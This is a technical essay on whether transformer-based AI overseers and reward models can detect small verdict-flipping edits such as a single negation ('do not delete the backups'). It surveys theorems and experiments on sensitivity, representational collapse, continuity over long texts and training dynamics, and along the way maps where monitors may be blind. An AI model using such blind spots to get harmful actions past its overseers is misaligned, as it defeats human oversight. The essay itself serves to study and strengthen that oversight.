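In a transformer, each position gathers information from the others through *attention*, which takes a weighted average of their vectors. If the weights are spread over n positions, flipping one bit shifts the average by only about 1/n. A network can avoid this by concentrating its attention on a few positions, but parity depends on every position.

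The network must then magnify a tiny difference. *Layer normalisation*, a standard step in transformers, can do this because it subtracts a vector's mean and divides by the spread of its entries, which enlarges differences when the spread is very small. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer with high average sensitivity needs either large weights or a large magnification of this kind, and that for parity the requirement grows with input length.

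Such solutions are fragile. Hahn and Rofin also prove that randomly nudging the parameters of a sufficiently wide transformer produces an expected squared change in its output on very long inputs of at least about as(f)/n when the answers are ±1, however small the nudge. For parity this bound is 1, so even the slightest nudge does serious damage. For the exclusive-or it is 2/n, which goes to zero as the input grows, so the theorem predicts no difficulty. Hahn and Rofin call the fragile solutions sharp minima, but that sharpness is about how the training error responds to changes in the parameters, not how a verdict responds to changes in a text.

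They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The fragility grew steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew for majority, the first bit alone and the mean of the bits. When a network did learn the parity of 25 bits, its training error fell to zero just as the fragility jumped.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of an overseer with few minimal pairs. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and tested how the networks labelled the rest. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the smallest training sets produced the least sensitive functions. So where the data leave a verdict open, a transformer tends to learn a less sensitive function. But a random function of ten bits has an average sensitivity of about 5, so this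 is a bias against functions considerably more sensitive than a negation.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, separate what a transformer can compute from what it learns. They prove that a one-layer transformer can't have an average sensitivity much above √n, which rules out parity. In such a transformer, attention produces only ratios of linear functions of the bits, so the output depends on the signs of a fixed number of simple polynomials. Earlier results bound how often those signs can flip. They also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at any length, without layer normalisation and with information flowing in only one direction, as in most language models. Current language models have far more than four layers, so if they fail to learn parity, it isn't for lack of suitable weights.

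### What transformers learn from strings of bits

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity while training transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. In one experiment, they trained the networks on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks made no errors. Sensitivity rose in both kinds of network, but it finished much lower in the transformers. Sensitivity also rose when the networks learned to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews in two collections, but there it didn't finish lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs.

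They also tested *sparse parities*, which multiply only k of the n bits. The exclusive-or is a sparse parity with k = 2. With k = 4 and n = 40, transformers learned the rule from 30,000 examples and applied it correctly to new strings, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs memorised the training strings and did little better than chance on new ones. However, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled with it.

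The transformers evidently did not treat a rule of sensitivity 4 as noise, even when the data contained real noise. Bhattamishra and colleagues also report that transformers could learn every function of three bits hidden among 50, even with 10% of the labels wrong. These functions include the exclusive-or of two bits, so this is the most direct evidence that a transformer can learn the logic of a single negation from scratch.

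But low sensitivity doesn't guarantee easy learning. At k = 5 and n = 100, the transformers failed to generalise well, even though only 5% of the positions affected the answer. In a sparse parity on random bits, no proper subset of the relevant positions gives any information about the answer, so the learner has to find the whole set. Among 100 positions there are 4,950 pairs, but about 75 million sets of five. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a theoretical result that gradient-based methods need a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k.

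Intermediate steps can remove much of this difficulty. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down a running parity, so that each step was only an exclusive-or of the next bit and the previous result. The fragility stayed low even at lengths around 300. A language-model judge that writes out its reasoning could in principle handle a chain of negations in the same way, but a reward model that returns a score immediately can't.

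### When a theorem rules out the first bit

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* replaces average sensitivity with the *sensitivity profile*, which counts how many strings have each level of sensitivity. It proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many strings where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Random weights therefore almost never produce a function without such strings at those lengths, and the paper argues that much of this restriction remains after training.

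This criterion gives a different ranking from average sensitivity. The exclusive-or has sensitivity 2 at every string, so the theorem rules it out along with parity. It also rules out FIRST, which has sensitivity 1 at every string. It doesn't rule out the AND of ten conditions, because about 99% of its strings have sensitivity 0.

| Verdict on 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Strings where no single flip matters | Ruled out at great lengths? | Result in experiments |
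|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | None | Yes | Not learned at 100 bits |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | None | Yes | Learned at 50 bits |
| FIRST | 1 | None | Yes | Learned at 100 bits |
| Majority | About 8 | About 84% | No | Learned at 100 bits |
| AND of ten bits | About 0.02 | About 99% | No | Not tested |

The paper's trained transformers learned FIRST despite the theorem. The paper calls this mismatch a crucial limitation and explains that the theorem applies only beyond some unknown length. By a rough calculation, that length is at least about 535 bits for a network 4,096 units wide with 32 layers, about the size of a small language model. For such a network, the theorem would require roughly n⁵⁹ strings of length n where no flip matters, and below 535 bits that is more than the total number of strings.

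A second result in the paper gives another reason not to apply such theorems directly. In practice, layer normalisation includes a small term to prevent division by zero. The paper proves that, with this term, any fixed transformer eventually fails on every non-constant function if it must answer with a minimum margin of confidence. These functions include majority, which transformers learn reliably. Taken literally, the result would rule out every overseer, so it can't help predict which distinctions an actual overseer will miss.

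### From bits to a negated sentence

These results give the blind-spot argument little support when the failure is a single negation. The verdict has an average sensitivity of 2, the theorem on fragile solutions does not constrain it at long lengths, and transformers learned such functions in practice. Chains of negations are harder, because a verdict that depends on a content word and four possible negations is a sparse parity of five bits, and transformers failed to learn one at 100 positions. However, few sentences negate the same verb four times.

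The experiments leave out much of what makes negation difficult in text. Their relevant bits stay at fixed positions, but "not" can appear anywhere and may apply to a verb several words away. English also has other ways to negate, such as "refrain from" and "under no circumstances". An overseer has to recognise all of these as the same bit before it can multiply that bit by another, and the count of 2 does not include this step. When Bhattamishra and colleagues varied the length of the strings in their tasks, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs disappeared. Hahn and Rofin's theorems cover only transformers in which information flows in both directions, and they describe the landscape of possible solutions without proving which one training finds.

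*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* questions whether average sensitivity suits large language models. Every token has some influence on their output, and the first and last tokens consistently have the most, so these models don't behave like functions that depend on only a few bits. The measure is also awkward for real-valued outputs, such as a reward model's scores.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted the measure to real text. They count how many non-overlapping parts of a text could each be changed to reverse the correct label. Across 15 language tasks, sensitivity was higher on the challenging tasks of the GLUE benchmark than on simple text classification. It predicted how well simple models performed, both classifiers that look at words individually and LSTMs without pretrained contextual embeddings,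 and which texts within a task were hard for them. Such models have to learn from the task's own examples how "not" combines with a verb, whereas a typical overseer's read-out receives vectors in which pretraining may already have combined them.

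## How a representation changes the sharpness of a small edit

We can write an overseer built on a pretrained language model as two steps,

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ turns a text x into its representation and g is the read-out. In most reward models φ(x) is the last-token vector h(x), and g(h) = w · h + b. The read-out's task depends on how far an edit moves φ and in which direction.

### A limit on the change in score

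Let L be the Lipschitz constant (the greatest steepness) of g. Then for any two texts x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

For a linear read-out, the change in score equals the length of w, times the distance φ moves, times the cosine of the angle between w and the move. So L is the length of w, and the score changes by L times the distance φ moves only if φ moves exactly along w.

Researchers often report the cosine of the angle between two representations instead of the distance between them. If both vectors have length 1, one converts to the other by

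‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

If an overseer should score "delete the backups" at −1 and "do not delete the backups" at +1, its scores must differ by 2. If its unit-length representations of the two instructions have a cosine of 0.98, the squared distance between them is 0.04, so the distance is 0.2. The read-out then needs a slope of at least 2 / 0.2 = 10.

| Cosine | Distance | Slope needed to go from −1 to +1 |
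|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.9998 | 0.02 | 100 |

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.98 are still 14% as far apart as two at right angles, so a cosine close to 1 is easy to misread as near identity.

*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound for a transformer's feed-forward network, which processes each position's vector separately. Suppose the correct outputs for two inputs differ by C, the inputs are at most δ apart, and the network's Lipschitz constant is L. Then the larger of its two errors is at least (C − Lδ)/2. The same argument works for a read-out. If the correct scores are −1 and +1, so that C = 2, and δ = 0.2 and the slope is at most 4, at least one score must be off by 0.6 or more. The best scores the read-out can give are −0.4 and +0.4.

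Those scores still have the right signs, so a shallow read-out can still rank the pair correctly, but by a smaller margin. Under the logistic formula used to train reward models, a gap of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence that the good instruction is better, and a gap of 0.8 to 69%. The length, topic and style of a text also affect its score, and their effects can easily exceed a gap of 0.8.

The bound allows a slope of 10, but a large Lipschitz constant amplifies every small disturbance in the input, including the irrelevant ones, as Jaiswal and colleagues point out about their own bound. Training may also be slow to reach such a slope. According to *When Distance Distracts* (2025), if a reward model ranks two pairs of responses equally badly, the pair with the closer representations produces the weaker update.

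### A small move makes the correct verdict sharper

If an edit barely changes the pretrained layers' output, the overseer gives the original and edited texts similar scores. But the correct verdict still flips between them, now over a shorter distance. That change is five times as steep when the cosine between the two vectors is 0.98 as when it is 0.5. The correct verdict changes gradually only if the representation moves the two texts far apart.

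The direction in which an edit moves φ matters as well as the distance, because a read-out uses the same w for every text. Suppose the edit that turns a harmful instruction into a harmless one moves φ by a distance of 1 in each of m contexts, such as backups, payroll and medical records. If it always moves φ in the same direction, a w of length 2 along that direction gives a gap of 2 every time, even in contexts the overseer never saw in training. If the m directions are at right angles to one another, the shortest w that gives a gap of 2 in all of them has length 2√m. For 100 contexts that is 20, twice the slope that a cosine of 0.98 required. This w gives a gap of zero in a new context if φ moves at right angles to all the earlier directions there too.

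Inserting "not" should raise the score of "delete the backups" and lower the score of "keep the backups". If it always added the same vector to the representation, a linear read-out would shift both scores by the same amount, and the exclusive-or problem would return however long the vector was. The pretrained layers therefore have to provide a direction for whether the backups survive, with "not" moving "delete" one way along it and "keep" the other. Researchers have measured the cosine between many sentences and their negations, but those measurements don't show whether such a direction exists.

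### The representation has to be named beforehand

Every verdict is smooth in some representation space, however sharp it is in the text. If φ(x) is the correct verdict itself and g returns it unchanged, then g is linear with slope 1, even if the verdict is the parity of the commas in the text. A natural reply to the blind-spot argument is that the verdict "is smooth in representation space", but without further detail we can't infer anything about a particular overseer from the existence of *some* representation in which a failure is gradual.

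The claim becomes testable once someone names a model, a layer and a token position before looking at the overseer's mistakes. This is straightforward for a probe on a frozen model, but harder for a reward model whose every layer changes in training, because the verdicts then partly shape the final representation. If such a reward model scores a minimal pair far apart, its last-layer vectors must be far apart or w must be long, so finding the vectors far apart shows little beyond the fact that training succeeded. The representation from before fine-tuning gives a more independent prediction, but fine-tuning may change that representation.

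The read-out g can be chosen just as freely. If φ gives every text a different vector, a lookup table can return the correct verdict for all of them. A substantive claim therefore has to restrict both φ and g. One such claim would be that the verdict on instructions about backups is linear in the layer 20 vectors of a certain model, where w has length at most 10 when those vectors have length 1.

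### Distance compared with spread

Even for a named representation, the slope a read-out needs depends on the units of the coordinates. If an edit moves only the first coordinate, by 0.002, the read-out needs a slope of 1,000 to go from −1 to +1. If the first coordinate of every text is multiplied by 100, the same edit moves it by 0.2, and a slope of 10 is enough. A linear read-out can still compute exactly the same functions as before, because dividing the first entry of its weight vector w by 100 undoes the change.

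Such rescaling does affect training, as the Fourier features showed, because gradient descent learns large-amplitude features faster. It doesn't affect whether the two classes overlap. To find that out, we have to compare the distance between the classes with the spread inside each of them, a ratio called *separation*. For a linear read-out, let Δ be the difference between the average score of texts that deserve approval and the average score of texts that deserve rejection. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores within each class. The separation along w is

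d = Δ / σ.

Making w longer multiplies Δ and σ by the same factor, so d doesn't change. If we always choose the w with the largest d, stretching or rotating the representation doesn't change d either.

Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, the two averages are 0.2 apart, and the overseer's threshold is midway between them. If σ is 0.05, the averages are d = 4 standard deviations apart and the overseer is wrong about 2.3% of the time. If σ is 0.4, d = 0.5 and it is wrong about 40% of the time. Both error rates are compatible with a cosine of 0.98 between the members of each pair.

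The relevant spread also depends on the overseer's job. Suppose most of the spread of 0.4 comes from the topic, which is the same for both members of a minimal pair. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the topic's contribution. The differences might then average 0.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, in which case the overseer would rank all but about 3 pairs in 100,000 correctly. If it instead judged instructions one at a time, using the same read-out and a single threshold, it would misjudge 40% of them. So a reward model, which is trained to compare responses to the same prompt, could rank minimal pairs almost perfectly but filter individual instructions poorly.

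Good separation on the texts used to choose w is no evidence that w will separate other texts. In a representation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear read-out can fit any assignment of verdicts to 4,097 texts unless their vectors are specially arranged, such as with three on one line. One therefore has to measure separation on fresh pairs, preferably from new contexts.

### Networks that stretch space near a boundary

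A network could separate inputs with different verdicts by learning to move its representation most where the verdict changes. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) looks for this effect. The idea goes back to Amari and Wu, who improved some small classifiers around 1999 by deliberately expanding the space near their decision boundaries.

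Let J be the Jacobian of φ with respect to the input. When φ has at least as many outputs as inputs, it multiplies the area (or volume) of a small patch of input space by

√det(JᵀJ).

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, this factor depends only on the length of the input vector. Such a network therefore doesn't stretch space to suit a particular task.

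Training changed the magnification. In the simplest experiment, networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden units learned to classify points on either side of a wavy line in the plane. After training, magnification peaked near the line, and the widest network had a clear ridge along it. For handwritten digits, the researchers gradually blended an image of a 7 into one of a 6. In the trained network, magnification was highest near the middle of the path, roughly where the predicted digit changed, and low at the two real images. A 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs behaved similarly, and the contrast between regions of high and low magnification grew with depth.

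The CIFAR-10 network stretched the space near the boundaries it had learned, including the mistaken ones. For an overseer trained in every layer, this suggests that stretching would reinforce whatever distinctions the training data had already made it learn. If the overseer had never learned a boundary between "delete the backups" and the approved instructions around it, the space between them would not be stretched.

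A frozen representation comes from training on a different task, so its stretching would match the overseer's boundary only by chance. The evidence on this is mixed. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled images with a method called Barlow Twins, then fitted a linear classifier to its representation. The representation was stretched near the classifier's boundaries, although the network had never seen the labels. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, another label-free method, and suspect that its way of normalising vectors makes ordinary distance the wrong measure.

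All of this evidence comes from images and toy problems, mostly along one- or two-dimensional slices of the input space. The blended images are unrealistic, and text has no counterpart to them. The paper also doesn't establish whether the stretching helps on new data. Too much stretching could make the network overly sensitive to small changes, which in an overseer would mean false alarms over harmless edits.

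### How far one token moves a transformer's output

One theoretical limit on how far a small edit can move a transformer's representation comes from attention, which dilutes each token's effect in a long text. According to *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), earlier work by Hahn established this for an *encoder*, a transformer in which every position attends to the whole text. Flipping one token in a text of n tokens changes the encoder's vectors at the other positions by an amount of order 1/n.

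A quantity of order 1/n can have a large constant factor. A transformer gives token i, with relevance score aᵢ, an attention weight of e^(aᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(aⱼ) over all tokens. If scores can range from −5 to 5, a single token can receive as much as 96% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 2% in a text of a million. This maximum eventually falls as 1/n, but at ordinary lengths the network could attend almost exclusively to "not" if it has learned to.

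#### Repeating the last token

Most current language models are *decoders*, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Barbero, Banino and colleagues prove in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) that decoders can undergo *representational collapse*. If two texts are identical except that the last token appears twice in the second, the final-layer vectors at their last tokens become arbitrarily close as the shared part grows longer.

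The proof needs the repeated token because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so the last token's own embedding carries through to the end. If two texts ended in different tokens, that difference alone could keep their final vectors apart. If both end in the same token, the vectors for that token start out equal, and only attention to the rest of the text can separate them. One extra copy among n tokens barely changes the attention average, so the vectors stay close in every layer. The proof also assumes that information about a token's position fades to nothing with distance. Pasten and colleagues object that no standard language model satisfies this assumption.

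Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to count the ones in a string of ones, and compared its representations with those for a string with one more digit. The difference shrank as the strings got longer, and at about 50 digits it was near the limit of machine precision. Language models often store numbers in bfloat16, a format in which consecutive values just above 1 are 1/128 apart. If rounding erases a difference, no read-out can detect it, however steep its slope. When the strings contained varied digits and differed only in whether they ended in a single one or two ones, the difference also shrank with length, but more slowly.

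Adding a few tokens can prevent the collapse. When the model had to copy a long string of ones, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart. So the sharpness of the same edit can vary with the format of the text around it. An overseer might run into the collapse with an extra zero at the end of a payment, if the tokenizer makes each digit its own token. The collapse would rarely matter for "do not delete the backups", because repeating the final word seldom determines whether an instruction is harmful.

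#### The continuity theorem

Pasten and colleagues prove a more general result for decoders. Causal attention makes the proof difficult because early positions average over very few tokens. The second position attends to only two, so a change to the first token can affect it a great deal. Even so, for a given transformer and any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that two texts of the same length and with the same last token produce outputs within ε of each other whenever they differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions. The fraction δ doesn't depend on the length of the text.

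The theorem is about next-token predictions, but its proof shows that the last token's vectors remain close through every layer, so it also covers a reward model with a linear read-out. For any such model, there is some length beyond which replacing any single token except the last changes the score by at most ε. The exception is irrelevant if every text ends with the same end marker. A harmful word in a long enough transcript would then have practically no effect on the score.

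The theorem gives no value for δ, which may be extremely small, so we can't use it to work out how long a text must be for the result to apply. It also compares texts position by position, so it usually gives no useful limit for an insertion such as "do not" near the start.

The proof's main condition is that the numbers that encode position stay within fixed limits, which is true of the common schemes. The proof doesn't cover some designs, including one that scales the attention scores with the logarithm of the text's length. When Pasten and colleagues added that scaling, sensitivity to changed tokens rose markedly. The proof also covers only a fixed number of reasoning steps, so it could fail to apply to a language-model judge that writes out more reasoning for longer texts.

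In one test, several language models predicted the next token after a string of 190 zeros. Changing one zero to another digit never altered the prediction in 100 attempts per model. This is weak evidence of a defect, since zero remains a sensible guess after 189 zeros and one other digit. A second test, which had clear right answers, used 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with a one-token syntax error, such as "for" in place of "=". Each model had to answer 1 if the code would compile and 0 otherwise. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer between versions for only 21% of the functions, and phi-4 never did. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family were more sensitive than smaller ones.

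The theorem covers all standard decoders, so the difference between models suggests that the architecture's limits aren't the whole explanation. A model that gives the same answer twice may simply be bad at spotting syntax errors. Pasten and colleagues recorded answer probabilities, and a linear probe might still have found the error in the representation.

#### Where the edit is, and where attention goes

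The position of an edit also matters, but the evidence is mixed on whether edits near the start or the end of the text have more effect. Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much the final vector can respond to each input token by adding up the routes that information can take through the layers. Early tokens have more routes to the final position. Consistent with this, Gemini 1.5 was much worse at reporting the last digit of "1…10" than the first digit of "01…1", and began to get the former wrong at around 300 digits. In the test with 190 zeros, however, Pasten and colleagues found that changes near the end had the most effect and changes near the start almost none. Barbero and colleagues' limit is only an upper one, and a trained model may not use all the available routes.

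Models learn to send much of their attention to a token that carries little information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the marker that begins the text. They argue that this prevents the vectors at different positions from blending together. To test the idea, they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a text and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread to the other positions much less with the marker in place than without it.

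Less blending helps an overseer by keeping different texts from drifting towards the same representation, but it also weakens an edit's effect on the last token, from which a reward model computes its score. "Greatest" and "best" mean nearly the same, so a model should react little to that swap. The experiment would have been more useful here if the replacement word had reversed the meaning.

#### Rare words and numbers

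Dilution applies to edits that the network has already encoded, but for some edits the problem may start earlier, at the embedding table. A token's embedding can receive a direct training signal only when the token appears in the data, and most tokens are rare. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that over 200 billion tokens of training, the rarest tokens in their reference text receive about 1,660 updates each, while the most common receive about 1.66 billion.

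They then took sentence templates, swapped one token for another, and measured the distance between the resulting vectors in a billion-parameter model. The pairs included drug names, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", and numbers, such as 1847 and 1849. The vectors stayed almost the same through most layers and moved apart only near the end. Numbers remained close even in the last layers. An overseer that checked doses or dates from such a representation would need its verdict to change very sharply in response to small changes in the vector.

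Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that once the middle layers erase a distinction, the later layers can't recover it. But the distances they measured grew again towards the end, which suggests that the middle layers kept some trace of the difference. They also report raw distances without comparing them with the spread of other texts, and a small distance may be enough to preserve the distinction if everything else in that layer is close together too. As a remedy, they propose supplying each token's identity again at every layer. This lowered prediction error in their tests, and they argue that it helps especially with rare tokens.

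### Distinct is not the same as well separated

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that a decoder is almost surely *injective*, meaning that it gives every distinct prompt a distinct vector at the last token. If so, the final vectors for "delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" always differ, and the information an overseer needs is never lost.

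The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts as a function of the model's parameters. For standard transformers this function is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters make the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts the same vector with probability zero, and the proof shows that gradient descent doesn't move the parameters into the set where the vectors are equal.

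For a safety argument, the injectivity proof is limited because it rules out only a distance of exactly zero between two representations. It allows a distance of 10⁻⁹, at which a read-out would need a slope of two billion to go from −1 to +1. This is consistent with the collapse and continuity theorems, in which the distance shrinks towards zero as the text grows but need not reach it. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas rounding can make two very close representations identical.

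An injective representation can still be useless to any read-out of moderate slope. As an extreme example, each text of 50 tokens could be represented by its place in an alphabetical list of all such texts, divided by the length of the list. No two texts share a representation, so no information about the text is lost. But with 100,000 possible tokens, neighbouring texts are 10⁻²⁵⁰ apart, and harmful and harmless texts are mixed throughout the list, so a read-out would need an extremely steep slope to separate them.

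Real models separate prompts far better than that. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.129 halfway through. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among 343 billion pairs. Some of those pairs differ by a single token, but it is always the last one, which affects the final vector most directly.

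Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position and running the model on them until the vectors match. It needs the vectors at every position, whereas a reward model's read-out receives only the last one. A search of this kind can find the word "not", but that doesn't imply that a single linear layer can.

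von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measures something closer to the slope bound, namely how far the representation moves per changed token. The estimates concentrate on the pairs of prompts for which it moves least. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, this worst-case movement shrank as the prompts grew longer. It also shrank markedly when von Strauss rounded the models' internal vectors to 4 bits, which produced a few exact collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the models' weights and not the vectors.

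The two papers also seem to disagree about length, but they use different measures. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between prompts rose at first with length and then levelled off. Two long prompts on unrelated subjects differ in most of their tokens, so if the distance stays level as prompts get longer, the distance per changed token shrinks.

The choice of measure also affects conclusions about depth. Nikolaou and colleagues report that distances typically increase from layer to layer. Von Strauss finds that the vectors also get longer with depth, and that after correcting for this, separation between prompts is roughly the same in every layer. The increase in distance therefore may not mean that small edits are easier to detect in later layers. Longer vectors might also account for some of the late growth in distance that Jaiswal and colleagues saw between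 drug names.

Both papers sample their prompts mostly from ordinary text, where two prompts usually differ in many ways. Neither measures how far an edit that reverses the verdict moves the representation compared with a harmless edit of the same size, or compares its distances with the spread within a class of texts. An overseer's error rate depends on both comparisons, and a smallest distance of 0.129 is compatible with almost any result for either.

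## What an overseer's training can learn from its representation

An overseer may give two instructions nearly the same score even if its representation separates them, because training must still produce a read-out that uses the separation. How quickly training does this depends on how much a training step on one text changes the scores of other texts.

### How one text's training changes another's score

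Suppose an overseer gives text x the score f(x), and training takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared error on another text, x′. The score of x then changes by approximately

−η · (f(x′) − y′) · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Here η is the step size, y′ is the correct score of x′, and ∇f(x) lists how fast the score of x changes as each trained weight changes. The function K is the overseer's *neural tangent kernel*, or *kernel* for short. If K(x, x′) is large, what the overseer learns about x′ carries over to x, and if it is zero, the score of x does not change.

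For a linear read-out on frozen layers, the trained weights are w and b, so the kernel is h(x) · h(x′) + 1. The 1 comes from b, which shifts every score equally, so we can leave it out. Suppose the representations of "delete the backups" (the bad instruction) and "do not delete the backups" (the good one) have length 1 and a cosine of 0.98. A step that raises the good instruction's score by 1 also raises the bad one's by 0.98, so the gap grows by only 0.02.

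### Patterns of error and their speeds

With many training texts, it is easier to follow patterns of error across all of them than to follow individual scores. An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a pattern φ for which

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φ(x′) = λ φ(x).

The average runs over the training texts, and the number λ is the pattern's *eigenvalue*. An error with the shape of φ keeps that shape as it shrinks. If the steps are small and the kernel doesn't change during training, the error in each eigenfunction shrinks independently of the others, as

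exp(−λt),

where t is the step size times the number of steps.

If the two instructions about backups are the only training texts, there are two eigenfunctions. One moves both scores in the same direction and has an eigenvalue of (1 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99. The other raises one score and lowers the other, and has an eigenvalue of (1 − 0.98)/2 = 0.01. The correct scores, −1 and +1, lie entirely along the second eigenfunction.

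| Eigenvalue | Error left at t = 5 | At t = 50 | At t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | Practically none | Practically none |
| 0.01 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

An overseer that stops training at t = 5 has learned the average score of the two instructions but has barely begun to tell them apart. The second eigenvalue is a quarter of the squared distance between the representations. If that distance halves, the read-out needs four times the training and, by the bound in the previous section, twice the slope.

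The loss of a reward model trained on comparisons depends only on the gap between two scores, not on their average. But *When Distance Distracts* points out that updates are still weaker when the two responses have similar representations. A training step changes the gap in proportion to the squared distance between the representations, so a step on a pair with a cosine of 0 has 50 times the effect of a step on an equally misranked pair with a cosine of 0.98. If the training data consist mostly of pairs of unlike responses, the model will therefore learn mostly about large differences.

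### The training texts set the eigenfunctions too

The definition averages over the training texts, so a network with the same representation has different eigenfunctions on different data. Suppose the two instructions about backups make up 1% of the training texts, and the other texts' representations are at right angles to the difference between the two instructions' representations. The eigenvalue of the pattern that separates the two instructions then falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and at t = 500 the overseer still has 95% of its error in that pattern.

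Other minimal pairs can make up for this. Suppose the training texts are 100 minimal pairs on different subjects, the two texts in each pair are 0.2 apart, and nothing else about the texts varies along the directions of the edits. If every edit moves the representation in the same direction, the pattern that separates the good texts from the bad ones has an eigenvalue of 0.01, the same as when the backups pair was the whole dataset. If the 100 directions are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue is 0.0001.

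An eigenvalue can also be exactly zero. If "not" added the same vector to every instruction, the exclusive-or problem would return, and the correct verdicts would form a pattern with an eigenvalue of zero. A linear read-out could not learn them however long it trained.

### When the eigenfunctions are ordinary waves

For some inputs, the kernel's eigenfunctions are waves, and its eigenvalues are then mostly ordered by frequency. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random starting weights and inputs on the surface of a sphere. They prove that, with a wide enough network and enough examples, the error in the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of at least λ shrinks to at most about 2(1 − λ)^T of its initial size after T steps, plus a small remainder. When λ is small, (1 − λ)^T is almost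 the same as exp(−λT).

If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, the eigenfunctions are *spherical harmonics*, the sphere's version of waves. Their *degree* plays the role of frequency. A harmonic of degree 1 changes steadily from one side of the sphere to the other, and harmonics of higher degree oscillate faster. When the sphere's dimension d is much larger than the degree k, Cao and colleagues give the eigenvalue a lower bound of order d^(1−k), which shrinks by a factor of about d with each extra degree.

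An exception is that the eigenvalue is zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards in this network, which has no bias terms. According to the theory, the network can therefore learn a pattern of degree 4 but not one of degree 3. Where frequency and eigenvalue lead to different predictions, the eigenvalue determines what the network learns.

Cao and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points in ten dimensions to learn a sum of spherical harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The networks fitted degree 1 first and degree 4 last, even when the higher-degree components were larger. The researchers then used uneven data, for example with three times as many points on one half of the sphere as on the other. Spherical harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions for such data, but the networks still fitted lower degrees faster. Frequency therefore seems to be a fair guide to what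 networks learn first when the data are moderately uneven, but representations of text may be much more uneven.

### How many examples a verdict needs

An overseer may also run out of examples before it runs out of training time. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, derive a formula for the average error of a model with a fixed kernel after it has fitted P examples. On average, the model recovers the fraction

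Pλ / (Pλ + κ)

of each eigenfunction in the target, where κ depends on P but is the same for every eigenfunction. So by the time the model has recovered 99% of an eigenfunction with an eigenvalue of 1, it has recovered about half of one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 and about 1% of one with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. The derivation uses an approximate method from statistical physics, but its predictions closely matched experiments on images.

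The difficulty of a task also depends on which eigenfunctions make up the correct answers, or target. Canatar and colleagues rank the eigenfunctions from largest to smallest eigenvalue and keep a running total of the target's share in each. The faster this total rises, the better the *task-model alignment*. If one target has a higher total than another at every rank on the same data, it has a lower relative error at every number of examples.

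In an example with handwritten digits, the kernel's eigenvalues were very similar on images of zeros and ones and on images of eights and nines. Yet the error fell faster for zeros and ones, where more of the target lay in the first few eigenfunctions. An overseer might similarly learn quickly to recognise requests about backups but slowly to tell whether they ask for deletion, even with the same kernel for both tasks.

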